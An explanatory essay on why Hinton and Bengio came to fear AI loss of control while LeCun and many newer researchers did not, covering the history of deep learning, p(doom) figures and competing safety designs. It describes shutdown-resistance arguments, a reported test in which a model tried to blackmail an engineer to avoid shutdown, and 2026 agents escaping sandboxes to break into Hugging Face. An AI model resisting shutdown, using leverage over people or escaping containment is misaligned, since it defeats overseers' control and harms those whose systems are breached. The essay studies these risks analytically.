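# Why some deep-learning pioneers worry more about AI risk than many newer AI researchers

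## What is the claim, and who counts as a pioneer?

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are two of the founders of deep learning, the method behind nearly all current artificial intelligence. Since 2023 both have publicly warned that advanced AI could escape human control and might even cause human extinction. Many people who entered AI research after them worry less, and some of those who do worry have tried to explain the difference. The claim that pioneers worry more comes in several versions, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

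### Neural networks before and after 2012

A neural network is a program made of many simple computing units with weighted connections between them. A learning algorithm adjusts the weights over many examples until the network's output is close to the right answer, so nobody has to write rules for recognising, say, a cat. A "deep" network has many layers of units.

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell University, built early neural networks in the late 1950s with a single layer of adjustable weights. This limited what they could do, and nobody had a good way to train more layers. AI researchers had largely rejected the approach by the early 1970s, according to *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025), a short history for the Computer History Museum. Hinton started his graduate work in 1972. "People thought I was just completely crazy to be working on neural nets," he recalled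 in Communications of the ACM's *Neural Net Worth*.

In 1986 Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams showed that an algorithm called backpropagation could train networks with several layers. It measures the error at the output and works backwards through the network, correcting the weights layer by layer. Yann LeCun, who had been a postdoctoral researcher under Hinton, used backpropagation to train networks to read handwritten digits. But neural networks could not consistently beat rival methods, and by the early 2000s only a small group, including Hinton, LeCun and Bengio, still believed in them.

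Two developments outside the group helped it succeed. In 2009 Fei-Fei Li and her students at Stanford finished ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs far larger than any before it, and graphics chips made the necessary computation affordable. In 2012 Hinton's students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered the ImageNet competition with AlexNet, a network that Krizhevsky had trained on two such chips in his bedroom. It almost halved the error rate. Hsu writes that almost none of the leading papers in computer vision used neural networks before AlexNet, and almost all of them did afterwards. In March 2019 the computing society ACM named Hinton, Bengio and LeCun the winners of the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science (ACM, 2019).

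Deep learning drew many new people into the field. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, had 1,676 attendees in 2012 and 19,756 in 2024, and NeurIPS (2025) counted about 26,400 registrants for 2025. If everyone who attended in 2012 had registered again in 2025, they would have made up about 6% of the total. The "median AI researcher" therefore very probably arrived after the boom began.

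Researchers who entered AI recently are not necessarily young, however. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compares AI papers from 2010–2012 with those from 2023–2025 on arXiv, the site where computer scientists post papers before review. Growth in the number of authors accounts for 97% to 103% of the growth in papers, depending on how one credits joint work (a share above 100% means that output per author fell slightly). But most authors new to arXiv's computer-science section had already published elsewhere.

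The year 2012 is still the natural dividing line. It defines pioneers as the researchers who did founding work on neural networks before the boom, and newer researchers as those who entered AI during or after it. Many people belong to neither group because they were already in AI before 2012 but worked on something else.

### What the worried are worried about

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's power over its future. One route to it is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. Someone can be worried about AI without fearing loss of control. They might, for example, fear what a dictator could do with obedient AI. Bengio calls an AI system superhuman if it outperforms people on a vast array of tasks, and superdangerous if it would also pose a significant threat once it had goals that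 lead to catastrophe. The skills he has in mind include strategic reasoning, manipulation and hacking, and he adds that a system doesn't have to beat people at everything to be a threat.

Researchers often express their worry as their p(doom), the probability they give to AI causing an existential catastrophe. But two people who both answer 10% may disagree a good deal if one counts only extinction within this century and the other counts any permanent loss of human power at any date.

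These numbers reflect the alignment problem, the difficulty of making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers intend. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), a history of research on existential safety, describes the problem as unsolved. Misalignment would be a nuisance if people could always switch off a faulty system, but instrumental convergence gives reason to doubt that they could. This is the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as staying switched on and gaining resources.

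The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the example of a very capable system whose only task is to make as many paperclips as possible. Nobody has given it an instinct for survival, but shutting it down would mean fewer paperclips, so a plan that keeps its overseers away from the off switch scores higher than one that lets them reach it. The same reasoning applies if the task is to find cures for cancer.

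Rewarding the system for accepting shutdown does not obviously help. Burden and colleagues report an analysis by Soares and others of a system with an off-button. The system will resist shutdown if it values shutdown less than carrying on, and it has a reason to make its overseers press the button if it values shutdown more. If the designers make the system indifferent between the two, it has a reason to take large risks and to force a shutdown in all but the best outcomes. The analysis assumes a system that chooses whatever maximises the expected value of some goal. Burden and colleagues point out that people do not obviously behave like that, and it is unclear whether a generally intelligent machine would.

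### Krueger's complaint

The best-known short statement of the claim is David Krueger's *Facing AI extinction*, published in New Scientist in April 2023. Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, asked why many of today's AI researchers play down a danger that earlier figures had foreseen. His example is Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid the foundations of computer science. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, Turing (1951) said that at some stage we should expect machines to take control, a warning Krueger quotes.

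Krueger says the reasons are mainly "cultural and historical". AI had been through several cycles of hype and disappointment. By 2012 most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence, and had narrowed their ambitions to particular tasks such as autonomous driving. When outsiders raised the question again, researchers dismissed them as ignorant and their worries as science fiction. In Krueger's experience, the researchers themselves often don't know the arguments.

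One of those arguments is that AI systems could outcompete us for resources, as humans used their cognitive abilities to outcompete other species, many of which died out. One objection is that people would stay in charge and use AI as a tool. He answers that many people would choose to deploy a system with a 99% chance of making them phenomenally rich and powerful, even if it had a 1% chance of escaping and killing everyone. If 69 people each took such a gamble independently, the chance that at least one would go wrong is about 50%.

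The article's evidence about what researchers think comes from one man's conversations over ten years. Krueger's memoir *Diary of a Doomer* describes how they began. When he joined Bengio's group at the University of Montreal in 2013, he expected the experts to have good reasons for calm, to look forward to AI replacing humanity, or not to have thought about the matter. Mostly they had not thought about it. Krueger later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that extinction risk was a taboo topic for most of his time in the field, and that researchers feared for their careers if they raised it. Not having heard an argument and being afraid to repeat it are different explanations, and each needs its own evidence.

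Before Krueger complained, an essay in IEEE Spectrum, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, had accused well-known researchers of "various forms of denial". The complaint took its present form in the spring of 2023, when Hinton and Bengio joined the warnings. That May both signed a one-sentence statement, which Krueger had initiated, that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023), reporting on it for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, counted more than 350 signatories. From then on, the pioneers in the argument were living colleagues whose views other researchers could ask about and dispute.

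Some disputed them at once. Sara Hooker, then head of the research nonprofit Cohere for AI, told VentureBeat that the public discussion treated worry about existential risk as if it were the field's dominant view. She and other critics said that most AI researchers are not highly concerned about it. Krueger agrees with them on that point, but they disagree about whether the majority has failed to consider the danger or has more pressing things to worry about.

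### Three readings

"The pioneers worry more" can mean at least three things. The first is that Hinton and Bengio worry more than the median AI researcher. The second is that the founders of deep learning, as a group, worry more than the people who came after 2012. The third is that, across the whole field, researchers with longer careers tend to worry more.

The statement about Hinton and Bengio is the easiest to check and tells us the least. Any large group has members far above its median. Suppose, with invented numbers, that deep learning had five founders, that their p(doom) figures were 40%, 30%, 1%, 1% and 0%, and that the median newcomer said 3%. Two founders would be far more worried than the median newcomer, while the median founder, at 1%, would be less worried. (The founders' mean would be 14.4%, so a writer who wanted a gap could still produce one by picking the right average.)

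The group of pioneers is so small that the share who worry about AI risk depends heavily on whom one counts. *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, a 2023 forum post, uses "pioneers" only for the three Turing laureates. Two of them are worried, while the third, LeCun, rejects the idea that AI could pose an existential risk. If one of the worried two changed his mind, the majority would no longer be worried. Jürgen Schmidhuber arguably counts as well, since his laboratory in Switzerland won four image-recognition contests with a neural network in 2011. Krizhevsky and Sutskever are harder to classify because they were graduate students when they built the network that started the boom.

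Hinton and Bengio were already founders of deep learning before they began to worry in this way. According to the second part of *Diary of a Doomer*, all three laureates played down the danger in the years after AlexNet. In Montreal at that time, Krueger, a master's student, argued for concern, while Bengio, one of his supervisors, said that people "read too much science fiction". This was the reverse of today's supposed pattern. Krueger is recalling these events more than a decade later and has a stake in the story, although he reprints an email he sent to the group at the time. If his account is right, having founded the field is not enough to make a person worry.

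Seniority also differs from pioneer status, because most senior researchers did not help found deep learning. In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao, Lu and Li (2025) followed the careers of more than 5,000 scientists who were active at the top machine-learning venues in the decade before AlexNet. Those who had already been successful, or who belonged to established teams, moved towards deep learning more slowly than the rest. The study covered research topics and citations, not attitudes to risk, but it does show that the typical veteran of 2012 was not a deep-learning pioneer like Hinton. If every founder of deep learning were terrified and the other veterans were calm, founders would worry more than newcomers, but length of career would be almost useless for predicting worry across the field.

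Not all veterans who worry about AI risk founded deep learning. Stuart Russell, co-author of the main AI textbook, began speaking publicly about the danger in 2013. Krueger recalls that deep-learning researchers dismissed him as a man of "good old fashioned AI".

There are several possible explanations for any gap. Researchers who dismiss the danger may not know the arguments about alignment, as Krueger believes. Hinton and Bengio, who expected much of neural networks when few others did, may still expect them to go further and faster than their colleagues do. Newer researchers may have salaries, grants and reputations that discourage them from holding or voicing the worry. Scientists late in their careers may speak more freely because they have less to lose. People who spent decades on an unpopular method may have the temperament for unpopular opinions. Or there may be no general gap, only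 heavy press coverage of two very famous men who are worried.

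## When and why did Hinton and Bengio become worried?

Hinton and Bengio both changed their minds in the first half of 2023, and each publicly explained the change soon afterwards. Their earlier views are harder to document. The main source for the mid-2010s is Krueger, who remembers both men playing down the danger. He tells a story about Bengio, whose student he was, but his only comment on Hinton is a passing remark about all three laureates.

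### The Montreal email dispute

In 2014 Bostrom, the philosopher behind the paperclip example, published *Superintelligence*, which argued that AI would become vastly more intelligent than people and then probably wipe them out. The media spread a simplified version of the argument, which Krueger says annoyed virtually every AI researcher. Bengio went on Radio-Canada to play down the worry. He then posted the interview to his research group's mailing list, along with an article criticising an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies.

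Krueger replied at once that he agreed more with the alarmists, "although certainly not entirely". He quoted the argument about resistance to shutdown from the research agenda that accompanied the letter, and added that nobody had yet designed a workable off-button. The thread had 66 replies, 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio, and the group also argued about it in person. Krueger most vividly remembers Bengio pointing out that whales have bigger brains than humans and aren't superintelligent.

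Krueger thinks little of the objections he heard, but this one has some merit. It is an objection to the idea that enough hardware will produce superhuman intelligence, and it is correct about brains, because size alone doesn't make a brain superhumanly intelligent. At the time, it was an open question whether size would be enough for neural networks. Evidence on that question later helped change Bengio's mind.

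This account is Krueger's recollection. He reprints his own opening email but none of Bengio's replies, so only his memory supports the whales and the remark about science fiction. He says Bengio softened within a year or two, calling the concern valid and worth a few people's time, though less pressing than other problems.

In a 2023 blog post, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio recalls reading a preprint of Russell's book *Human Compatible* in 2019. The book warns that humanity could lose control of superhuman AI. Bengio writes that he understood the argument "intellectually" but continued to believe that AI research was on a good course.

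He lists the beliefs that had made the danger seem distant. Human-level AI seemed plausible but decades to centuries away. The systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to feel threatening. He expected society to collect large benefits long before any danger arrived. And since human-level AI would probably work quite differently from current systems, it was hard to see how anyone could design safety mechanisms for it in advance. The first belief matters most because the last two depend on it. Benefits would come first and methods would probably change if human-level AI were a century away, but neither is a safe assumption if it is ten years away.

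Bengio also describes a motive for ignoring the risk. He had built his career and identity around the idea that his work did good, and found it painful to think it might be destructive. People in that position, he writes, tend to brush the thought aside or take comfort in reassuring arguments. He did take other ethical questions about AI seriously. He helped start the discussions that led to the Montreal Declaration on responsible AI in 2017 and 2018, and he favoured a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. But he had both reasons to ignore loss of control and a wish to ignore it, so even he can't easily tell how much each contributed.

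### Hinton's argument from digital intelligence

In 2018 Hinton still looked to the brain for ideas about how machines should learn. He told Martin Ford in *Architects of Intelligence* that the brain might not use backpropagation, and that whatever it used instead would be "an interesting candidate for artificial systems". By 2023 he thought backpropagation might be a better way to learn than whatever the brain uses.

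The first signs of worry came from Hinton, in a CBS interview in March 2023. According to the transcript in *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*, he said that until quite recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, but now thought it might take 20 years or less. He wouldn't completely rule out five. When asked about the chance of AI wiping out humanity, he called it "not inconceivable". His worries then were largely about people. He expected Vladimir Putin to use autonomous weapons as soon as he had them, and he distrusted a political system that needs everybody to be sensible.

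By early May Hinton had left Google and told MIT Technology Review that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than us, as Fortune (2023) reported. He gave his reasons that week in a conference talk, which Brown summarised in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*.

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, which are only numbers, so anyone who copies them to a second computer has a second network that behaves in exactly the same way. If the two copies are then trained on different books, each uses backpropagation to work out how its weights should change. The copies exchange these changes and average them, so both learn from both books. With ten thousand copies, each one benefits from what all the others have been trained on. Hinton said, "Whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know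 it."

Brains cannot pool knowledge like this. No two brains are wired the same way, so the strength of a connection in one person's brain is of no use to another's. A physicist teaching quantum mechanics has to put it into sentences and hope that the student's brain changes in the right way. Bengio, citing a talk that Hinton gave in Cambridge that May, puts the speed of spoken language at 39 bits per second. At that speed, reading out one full set of changes to a fairly small network, with a billion weights stored in 16 bits each, would take about 13 years without a pause.

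Hinton also inferred that backpropagation may be a better way of learning than whatever the brain does. Models such as GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March, have far fewer connections than a human brain, yet he said that they hold a thousand times as much knowledge as a person, so each connection must store much more.

This inference is weaker than the point about copying. Some of GPT-4's advantage in knowledge comes from training on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Children learn to talk from a tiny fraction of that amount. Backpropagation could be better than the brain at packing facts into few connections but worse at learning from few examples, so comparing total knowledge can't show which learner is better overall.

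The argument about copying holds even if AI's learning algorithm is no better than the brain's. Bengio says that even if AI systems use only the principles behind human intelligence, digital hardware will make them more intelligent than people. If a machine can learn roughly as well as one person, many copies that pool their learning should come to know far more than any person. That is a strong reason to doubt that AI would stop at the human level. But we can't conclude from it when machines will learn as well as people do, or how much better that knowledge would make them at strategy.

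It also doesn't establish what such a system would try to do. A network that had learned the contents of every library on Earth might only answer questions. To show that it would be dangerous, Hinton needs a separate argument about goals, and he gave a clear version in a July 2025 interview, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025). An AI agent has to be able to set itself subgoals, just as someone travelling from Switzerland to North America must first get to an airport. According to the instrumental convergence argument, a capable agent's subgoals would come to include power and survival. Hinton added the condition "other things being equal", which matters a good deal because a system that also valued obeying people might have stronger reasons not to seek power.

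He pointed to some evidence that other things are not equal. A language model had tried to blackmail an engineer who was going to switch it off, although nobody had trained it to do so. This happened in a test at the AI company Anthropic, so it shows what a model can do under contrived conditions, but not how often models would do it in ordinary use.

Hinton also appeals to precedent. On BBC Radio 4, as ZME Science reported, he asked how many examples anyone knows of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. The exception he gives is a baby controlling its mother. He has since proposed giving AI something like maternal instincts, and he discussed the idea with Zhao in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*. Here he accepts that AI will become more intelligent than people and hopes to make it safe through its goals, which his argument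 about digital intelligence doesn't address.

### Bengio in the winter and spring of 2023

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures, and he found some. Within a month or two he was more impressed than dismissive. The system had mostly mastered language, which he had not expected.

GPT-4 then made visible progress on what Bengio calls system 2 abilities, meaning slow, deliberate reasoning. He had spent years trying to bring these abilities to neural networks, and had argued in his papers that current methods lacked some necessary ingredients. Yet OpenAI had probably not changed the design fundamentally. It had used more computing power, longer training, and more or better data. Although large brains had not made whales superintelligent, scale seemed to be improving neural networks a great deal.

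Bengio had also been working for over two years on a new training method that he thought might close the remaining gap. He had once said human-level AI was decades to centuries away, but he now expected it in "5 to 20 years with 90% confidence".

Bengio's reasoning about how an AI could go rogue builds on that estimate. He argued that once machines reach the human level, the advantages of digital hardware will take them past it. Even a chatbot that only answers questions could then be dangerous, because a programmer can easily turn it into an agent that pursues goals on the internet. AutoGPT, a program that wrapped a language model in this way, had just demonstrated this. After reading more about AI safety, Bengio concluded that nobody knew how to make such an agent controllable, so within a few years more powerful systems could cause a catastrophe through carelessness, malice, or a loss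 of human control.

The argument's weak point is that not knowing how to guarantee control shows that control might fail, but not how likely it is to fail. Bengio responds by considering how to act when the odds are unknown. He recalls two physicists who in 1939 considered whether a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Enrico Fermi put the chance at 10% and thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility. Leo Szilard thought it was to assume a chain reaction would happen and take every precaution. Bengio thinks scientists should not claim what they can't support, but decision-makers should take precautions before there is proof. Two researchers could agree on all the evidence about AI and still disagree, as Fermi and Szilard did, about what the cautious response is.

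In early May 2023, Bengio told the Associated Press that his "main concern" was that people would exploit chatbots for disinformation and cyberattacks and to destabilise democracies. He also described himself as "pretty much aligned" with Hinton but more optimistic by temperament (O'Brien, 2023, *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings*). Misuse was thus a prominent fear for both men at first, and their fear of what AI might do by itself grew over the following weeks and months.

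### LawZero and the events of 2026

In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit that tries to build AI without goals of its own. LawZero's initial funding was $30 million according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* and $40 million according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* Its proposed system, Scientist AI, would estimate how likely statements are to be true. One use would be to monitor AI agents and block actions it rated too risky.

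The design is based on a theory of where unwanted goals come from, a question Hinton's digital-intelligence argument doesn't answer. Companies first train a model to imitate vast amounts of human writing, then reward it for answers that users approve of. Bengio's team argues that imitation can pass on human drives, and that rewards can teach a model to pursue approval for its own sake. The results could range from flattery to deception and resistance to shutdown, according to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the team's mathematical safety case in July of that year.

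Scientist AI would instead learn to treat "someone claimed X" as a different statement from "X is true", so that it explains what people write without adopting their aims. Its training would reward it only for how well its hypotheses explain the data, not for the effects of its predictions. Suppose it forecasts that a bank will fail, and the forecast starts a run on the bank. Ordinary training might reward the system for being right and so teach it to cause the events it predicts. LawZero's method is meant not to reward that. The team concludes that training is very unlikely to make such a system dangerous if certain conditions hold. How reassuring this is depends on whether a real system, trained at full scale, would meet those conditions.

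The work made Bengio more optimistic. In January 2026 he told Fortune that three years earlier he had felt desperate, with no idea how to solve the problem, but that he was now very confident that people could build AI without hidden goals. According to HotNews.ro's Romanian report on the interview, *Cel mai citat cercetător din lume afirmă că a devenit mult mai încrezător*, his optimism about humanity's future had grown by a large margin.

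That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their confinement and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In September, Bengio wrote in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that agents had done things that would be crimes if a person did them, and had coordinated towards goals that nobody had specified. He later told CBS News, in *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, that he now expects things could go wrong earlier than he thought before the incident, and that LawZero has turned to shorter-term goals as a result. He still calls himself an optimist by nature. A person can believe that a safe design exists and still fear that the companies will build something dangerous first.

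Hinton's worry has grown too. In December 2025 he told CNN that AI had advanced faster than he had expected and had become better at reasoning and deceiving people, Storyboard18 reported in *Godfather of AI warns software engineering jobs may shrink sharply by 2026*. In November 2026 he addressed the leaders of the European Union in Dublin. He wants developers to convince an independent body that a model is safe before releasing it, as drug makers must with a new medicine, according to the Turkish broadcaster NTV in *Yapay zekanın babasından yeni uyarı* (2026).

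Two days before the Dublin meeting, Hinton said he had been the one scaring people, by telling them that AI might outsmart us within ten years. Then he had heard Paul Christiano talk about the next 18 months. "And that's terrifying," he said, according to Freedom Bunker's *That’s Terrifying* (2026). Christiano helped develop the method of training chatbots on human feedback and now sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. He made his name well after 2012, so here a newer researcher alarmed a pioneer, as Krueger had tried to do in Montreal.

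### What their percentages measure

In a 2024 video quoted in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from If Anyone Builds It, Hinton gave his own estimate of the existential threat as more than 50%. He said he doesn't usually give that figure because other people think the risk is lower, and that 10% to 20% would be plausible once he took into account the opinions of everybody he knew.

The adjustment is large. Suppose his own estimate is 50%, his colleagues' average is 5%, and he takes a weighted average of the two to reach 15%. He would then be giving his own estimate a weight of about 22% and theirs 78%.

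Hinton's 10% to 20% estimate already takes other researchers' opinions into account, so comparing it with the median researcher's answer understates their disagreement. His figure above 50% is the fairer comparison if the other researchers are reporting their own unadjusted judgement, but the lower range is better if they have also moved towards their colleagues' views.

Hinton's later estimates cover different outcomes and time periods. The Guardian's *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity* (2024) presented 10% to 20% as a more alarming estimate than before, although Hinton had given the same range in the video after allowing for other people's views. The September 2026 figure came from a claim by Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic. When a BBC presenter asked Hinton about it, he replied that nobody knows how to estimate such a thing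 but that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026).

| Date | Who, and where | Event | Probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Bengio, interview | AI "turns out catastrophic" | about 20% | If Anyone Builds It |
| 2024 | Hinton, video | Existential threat, his own view | more than 50% | If Anyone Builds It |
| December 2024 | Hinton, BBC Radio 4 | Human extinction within 30 years | 10% to 20% | The Guardian |
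| July 2025 | Hinton, AI for Good summit | AI destroys all of humanity within 20 years | about 20% | Digital Watch |
| December 2025 | Hinton, CNN | AI takes over the world, no date given | 10% to 20% | Storyboard18 |
| September 2026 | Hinton, BBC Newsnight | AI kills all humans within 10 years | 10% "not unreasonable" | NDTV Profit |

Hinton's September 2026 figure is lower than his July 2025 one, but it covers half the time, so it doesn't necessarily mean he became less worried. If the risk were the same every year, 20% over 20 years would be about 10.6% over ten, which is almost exactly the figure he accepted on Newsnight. A constant yearly risk is a crude assumption, since the danger presumably depends on when machines overtake people, and Hinton himself calls the numbers "gut feelings".

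Hinton's figures show that he takes the danger very seriously, but his record as a forecaster doesn't justify using them to judge whether he became a few percentage points more or less worried from one year to the next. In 2016 he predicted that AI would largely replace radiologists within five years, and he now says he was wrong by about a factor of three.

Bengio's worry depends less on a specific probability estimate. In October 2025 he told the Wall Street Journal that even a 1% chance of extinction, or of the destruction of our democracies, would be unacceptable (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*). Someone with a p(doom) of 1% could therefore be as alarmed as Bengio, but a survey that asked only for probabilities would classify that person as unworried.

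### The arguments came first

Bengio received the argument about shutdown by email in the mid-2010s, if Krueger's account is right, and he evaluated Russell's book-length version in 2019. He accepted the conclusion in 2023. The central argument had stayed much the same, but he had come to expect human-level AI sooner. He did his more serious reading on AI safety after that expectation had begun to change.

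Hinton's views also began to change because of what the machines could do. By March 2023 he had already shortened his timeline, though he was still talking mainly about Putin. It is less clear when he first took in the argument about goals, because he hasn't described his earlier thinking in as much detail as Bengio has.

Both men are describing their own thinking, and people like to believe that evidence changed their minds. Bengio warns that his thinking is probably still biased. But he wrote his account within months of the change, and Hinton's interviews from 2018 and March 2023 record what he thought at the time.

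Knowing the arguments may still have been necessary. A researcher who was just as surprised by GPT-4, but had never read anything like Russell's book, might have concluded only that the technology was about to become very useful. But knowing them was not enough, because in 2019 Bengio understood the case for worry and was glad that a few people were working on it, yet he went back to trying to give neural networks the ability to reason deliberately.

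## Do the other founders share their concern?

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, said in an interview that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity (Forlini, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, 1 October 2026). He stayed with neural networks through the same lean years as the other two, so he is unlikely to be missing anything basic about how the networks work.

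In a conversation with a Google executive, published in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he also said he had no doubt that machines would one day be as intelligent as people in all domains. He isn't worried because he believes that language models, the technology behind today's chatbots and agents, will not reach that level, and that engineers can design the systems that do reach it to keep people in control. His case depends mostly on the second claim, because if only the first is true, the danger would still come later from a different kind of system.

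### Why LeCun thinks language models are a dead end

A language model learns by predicting the next word. This works because the number of possible words is finite, so the network can give each one a probability. LeCun spent more than ten years trying to do the same with video, which is far harder. Even a 100-by-100-pixel greyscale picture with 256 shades has 256<sup>10,000</sup> possible versions, a number with about 24,000 digits. Nobody knows how to spread probabilities usefully over that many pictures, and most of the detail is unpredictable.

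LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). One part of the network turns the input into an abstract summary that leaves out unpredictable details, and another part makes its predictions within that summary. He compares this to the gas law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its temperature without tracking individual molecules. The main difficulty in training is that the network can give every input the same summary, which makes prediction trivial and useless.

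He wants to use such networks as world models. A world model predicts the next state of the world from its present state and an action the system might take. A system with a world model can plan by trying out sequences of actions in the model until it finds one that leads to the goal. A pure language model produces its answer word by word and does no such search. Some newer systems generate many candidate answers and use a second network to choose among them, which LeCun regards as a very primitive kind of search. He also thinks companies can't fix the shortcomings by paying experts to write example answers, because there will always be questions the experts didn't cover.

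In April 2026 Yann LeCun told an audience that the industry's bet on language models reaching human-level intelligence was "complete BS", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). By then his own company, AMI Labs, had raised over $1 billion to develop world models.

Much of this argument concerns the physical world, where LeCun's evidence is best. But an AI system can do much harm without understanding how objects move. Hacking and manipulation take place in code and language, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't need a physical body. LeCun grants that language models are superhuman at translation and some coding, as French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reported from a Paris trade fair. Bengio's definition of a dangerous system doesn't require it to beat people at everything, so the definition holds even if LeCun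 is right about the route to human-level AI.

LeCun also sees risks in current systems. At Brown he said that it "might be dangerous" to let agents act when they can't predict the outcome of their actions. According to the show notes for Unsupervised Learning's *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm* (2026), he considers language models "intrinsically unsafe". Bengio would agree, but his concern is hidden goals, while LeCun's is poor foresight.

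LeCun and Bengio don't differ hugely about timing either. While LeCun was still at Meta, he thought new designs could bring human-level AI within 5 to 10 years, according to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*. That falls within Bengio's 2023 range of 5 to 20 years. LeCun has since become more cautious, saying at Brown that in five years researchers might at best be convinced that they were on a good path. But even when he held the shorter estimate, it did not alarm him.

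### Can engineers leave out the wish to dominate?

LeCun wants AI that is controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning", according to a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* Fine-tuning is further training that makes a model's bad answers less likely, but it doesn't guarantee good answers in situations the training didn't include. In LeCun's "objective-driven" systems, the safety rules would instead be part of the calculation that selects each action.

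One can write the idea down in a simplified form. Let *s<sub>t</sub>* be the state of the world at time *t* and *a<sub>t</sub>* the action taken then. The world model *f* predicts the next state:

*s<sub>t+1</sub>* = *f*(*s<sub>t</sub>*, *a<sub>t</sub>*)

The system looks for the sequence of actions that minimises a cost *C*(*s<sub>T</sub>*), which measures how far the final state is from the goal. It rejects any plan that breaks a guardrail, a condition such as *g*(*s<sub>t</sub>*) ≤ 0 that must hold at each step. For example, a robot's quickest route to fetch coffee might involve knocking someone over. If *g* measures collisions with people, the robot rejects that route and takes a slower one. It can do this even if the situation wasn't in its training data, as long as its world model predicts the collision.

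LeCun adds that such a system would have no reason to want power. He thinks domination is a product of human evolution and doesn't follow from intelligence (*Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte*, 2026). *Risk and responsibility at the frontier of AI* (Bojić, 2025) cites a 2024 interview in which he said that domination requires "hard-wired drives", which engineers can simply omit. He expects scientists to direct AI systems much as professors direct doctoral students who may be cleverer than they are. "We will still be their boss," he told Manyika.

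This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that intelligence brings a lust for power, but not to Hinton, whose argument from instrumental convergence doesn't depend on a built-in drive. LeCun's design seems especially vulnerable to that argument because, like the system assumed in the off-button analysis, an objective-driven planner picks whatever best serves its goal. If its world model is good enough to predict that being switched off will leave the coffee unfetched, plans that prevent the switching-off will score better on its objective.

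A guardrail could forbid those plans. The dispute is then about whether engineers can write guardrails that catch every seriously harmful plan, including ones they haven't thought of. The system checks its guardrails against predicted states, which are summaries that leave out detail removed by training. A harm that shows up only in the missing detail would pass the check. The search can also exploit gaps in the guardrails, because it looks for the plan that scores best among those the rules don't exclude.

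LeCun compares making AI safe to making aeroplanes safe through careful engineering and regulation. The comparison is encouraging because engineers have made flying safe, but they did so partly by investigating crashes. If a capable AI system escaped control, there might be no chance to correct the design afterwards.

Bengio agrees with LeCun that safety should come from how a system is built. With Scientist AI, he goes further and tries to remove the system's own goals. But he told the podcast host Wiblin that with stakes this high, people should try several technical approaches. LeCun seems to treat safety as a normal part of engineering a product, while Bengio wants evidence that the safety measures will work before anyone builds the product.

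Their disagreement became concrete after the Hugging Face attack. LeCun told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain them, were leaky and badly designed. He called such incidents "totally preventable". Buntz (2026) reports in *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge* that Hinton, on stage in Las Vegas in August, described AI systems "doing things people did not intend them to do".

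Both descriptions can be accurate. An agent told to get a high score may do what it was asked in a way nobody intended, which is a standard example of the alignment problem. LeCun is probably right that better sandboxes would have stopped these agents. But AI laboratories build the sandboxes, and he says many laboratories lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity. His diagnosis therefore gives even someone who thinks the technology is controllable a reason to worry about careless deployment.

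LeCun worries about some AI risks, but not about loss of control. In 2024 he called the concentration of power through proprietary systems "a much bigger danger than everything else" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). De Agostini (2026) noted in *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* that in the Fortune interview he was more worried about large companies shaping regulation to shut out competitors than about extinction. On jobs, he tells people to listen to economists and not to Hinton, Bengio or himself, according to Business Today's *‘Dario is wrong, knows absolutely nothing...’*.

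### Founders outside the 2018 award

The same distinction matters for the other founders, since several of them have criticised the AI industry without predicting that machines will escape.

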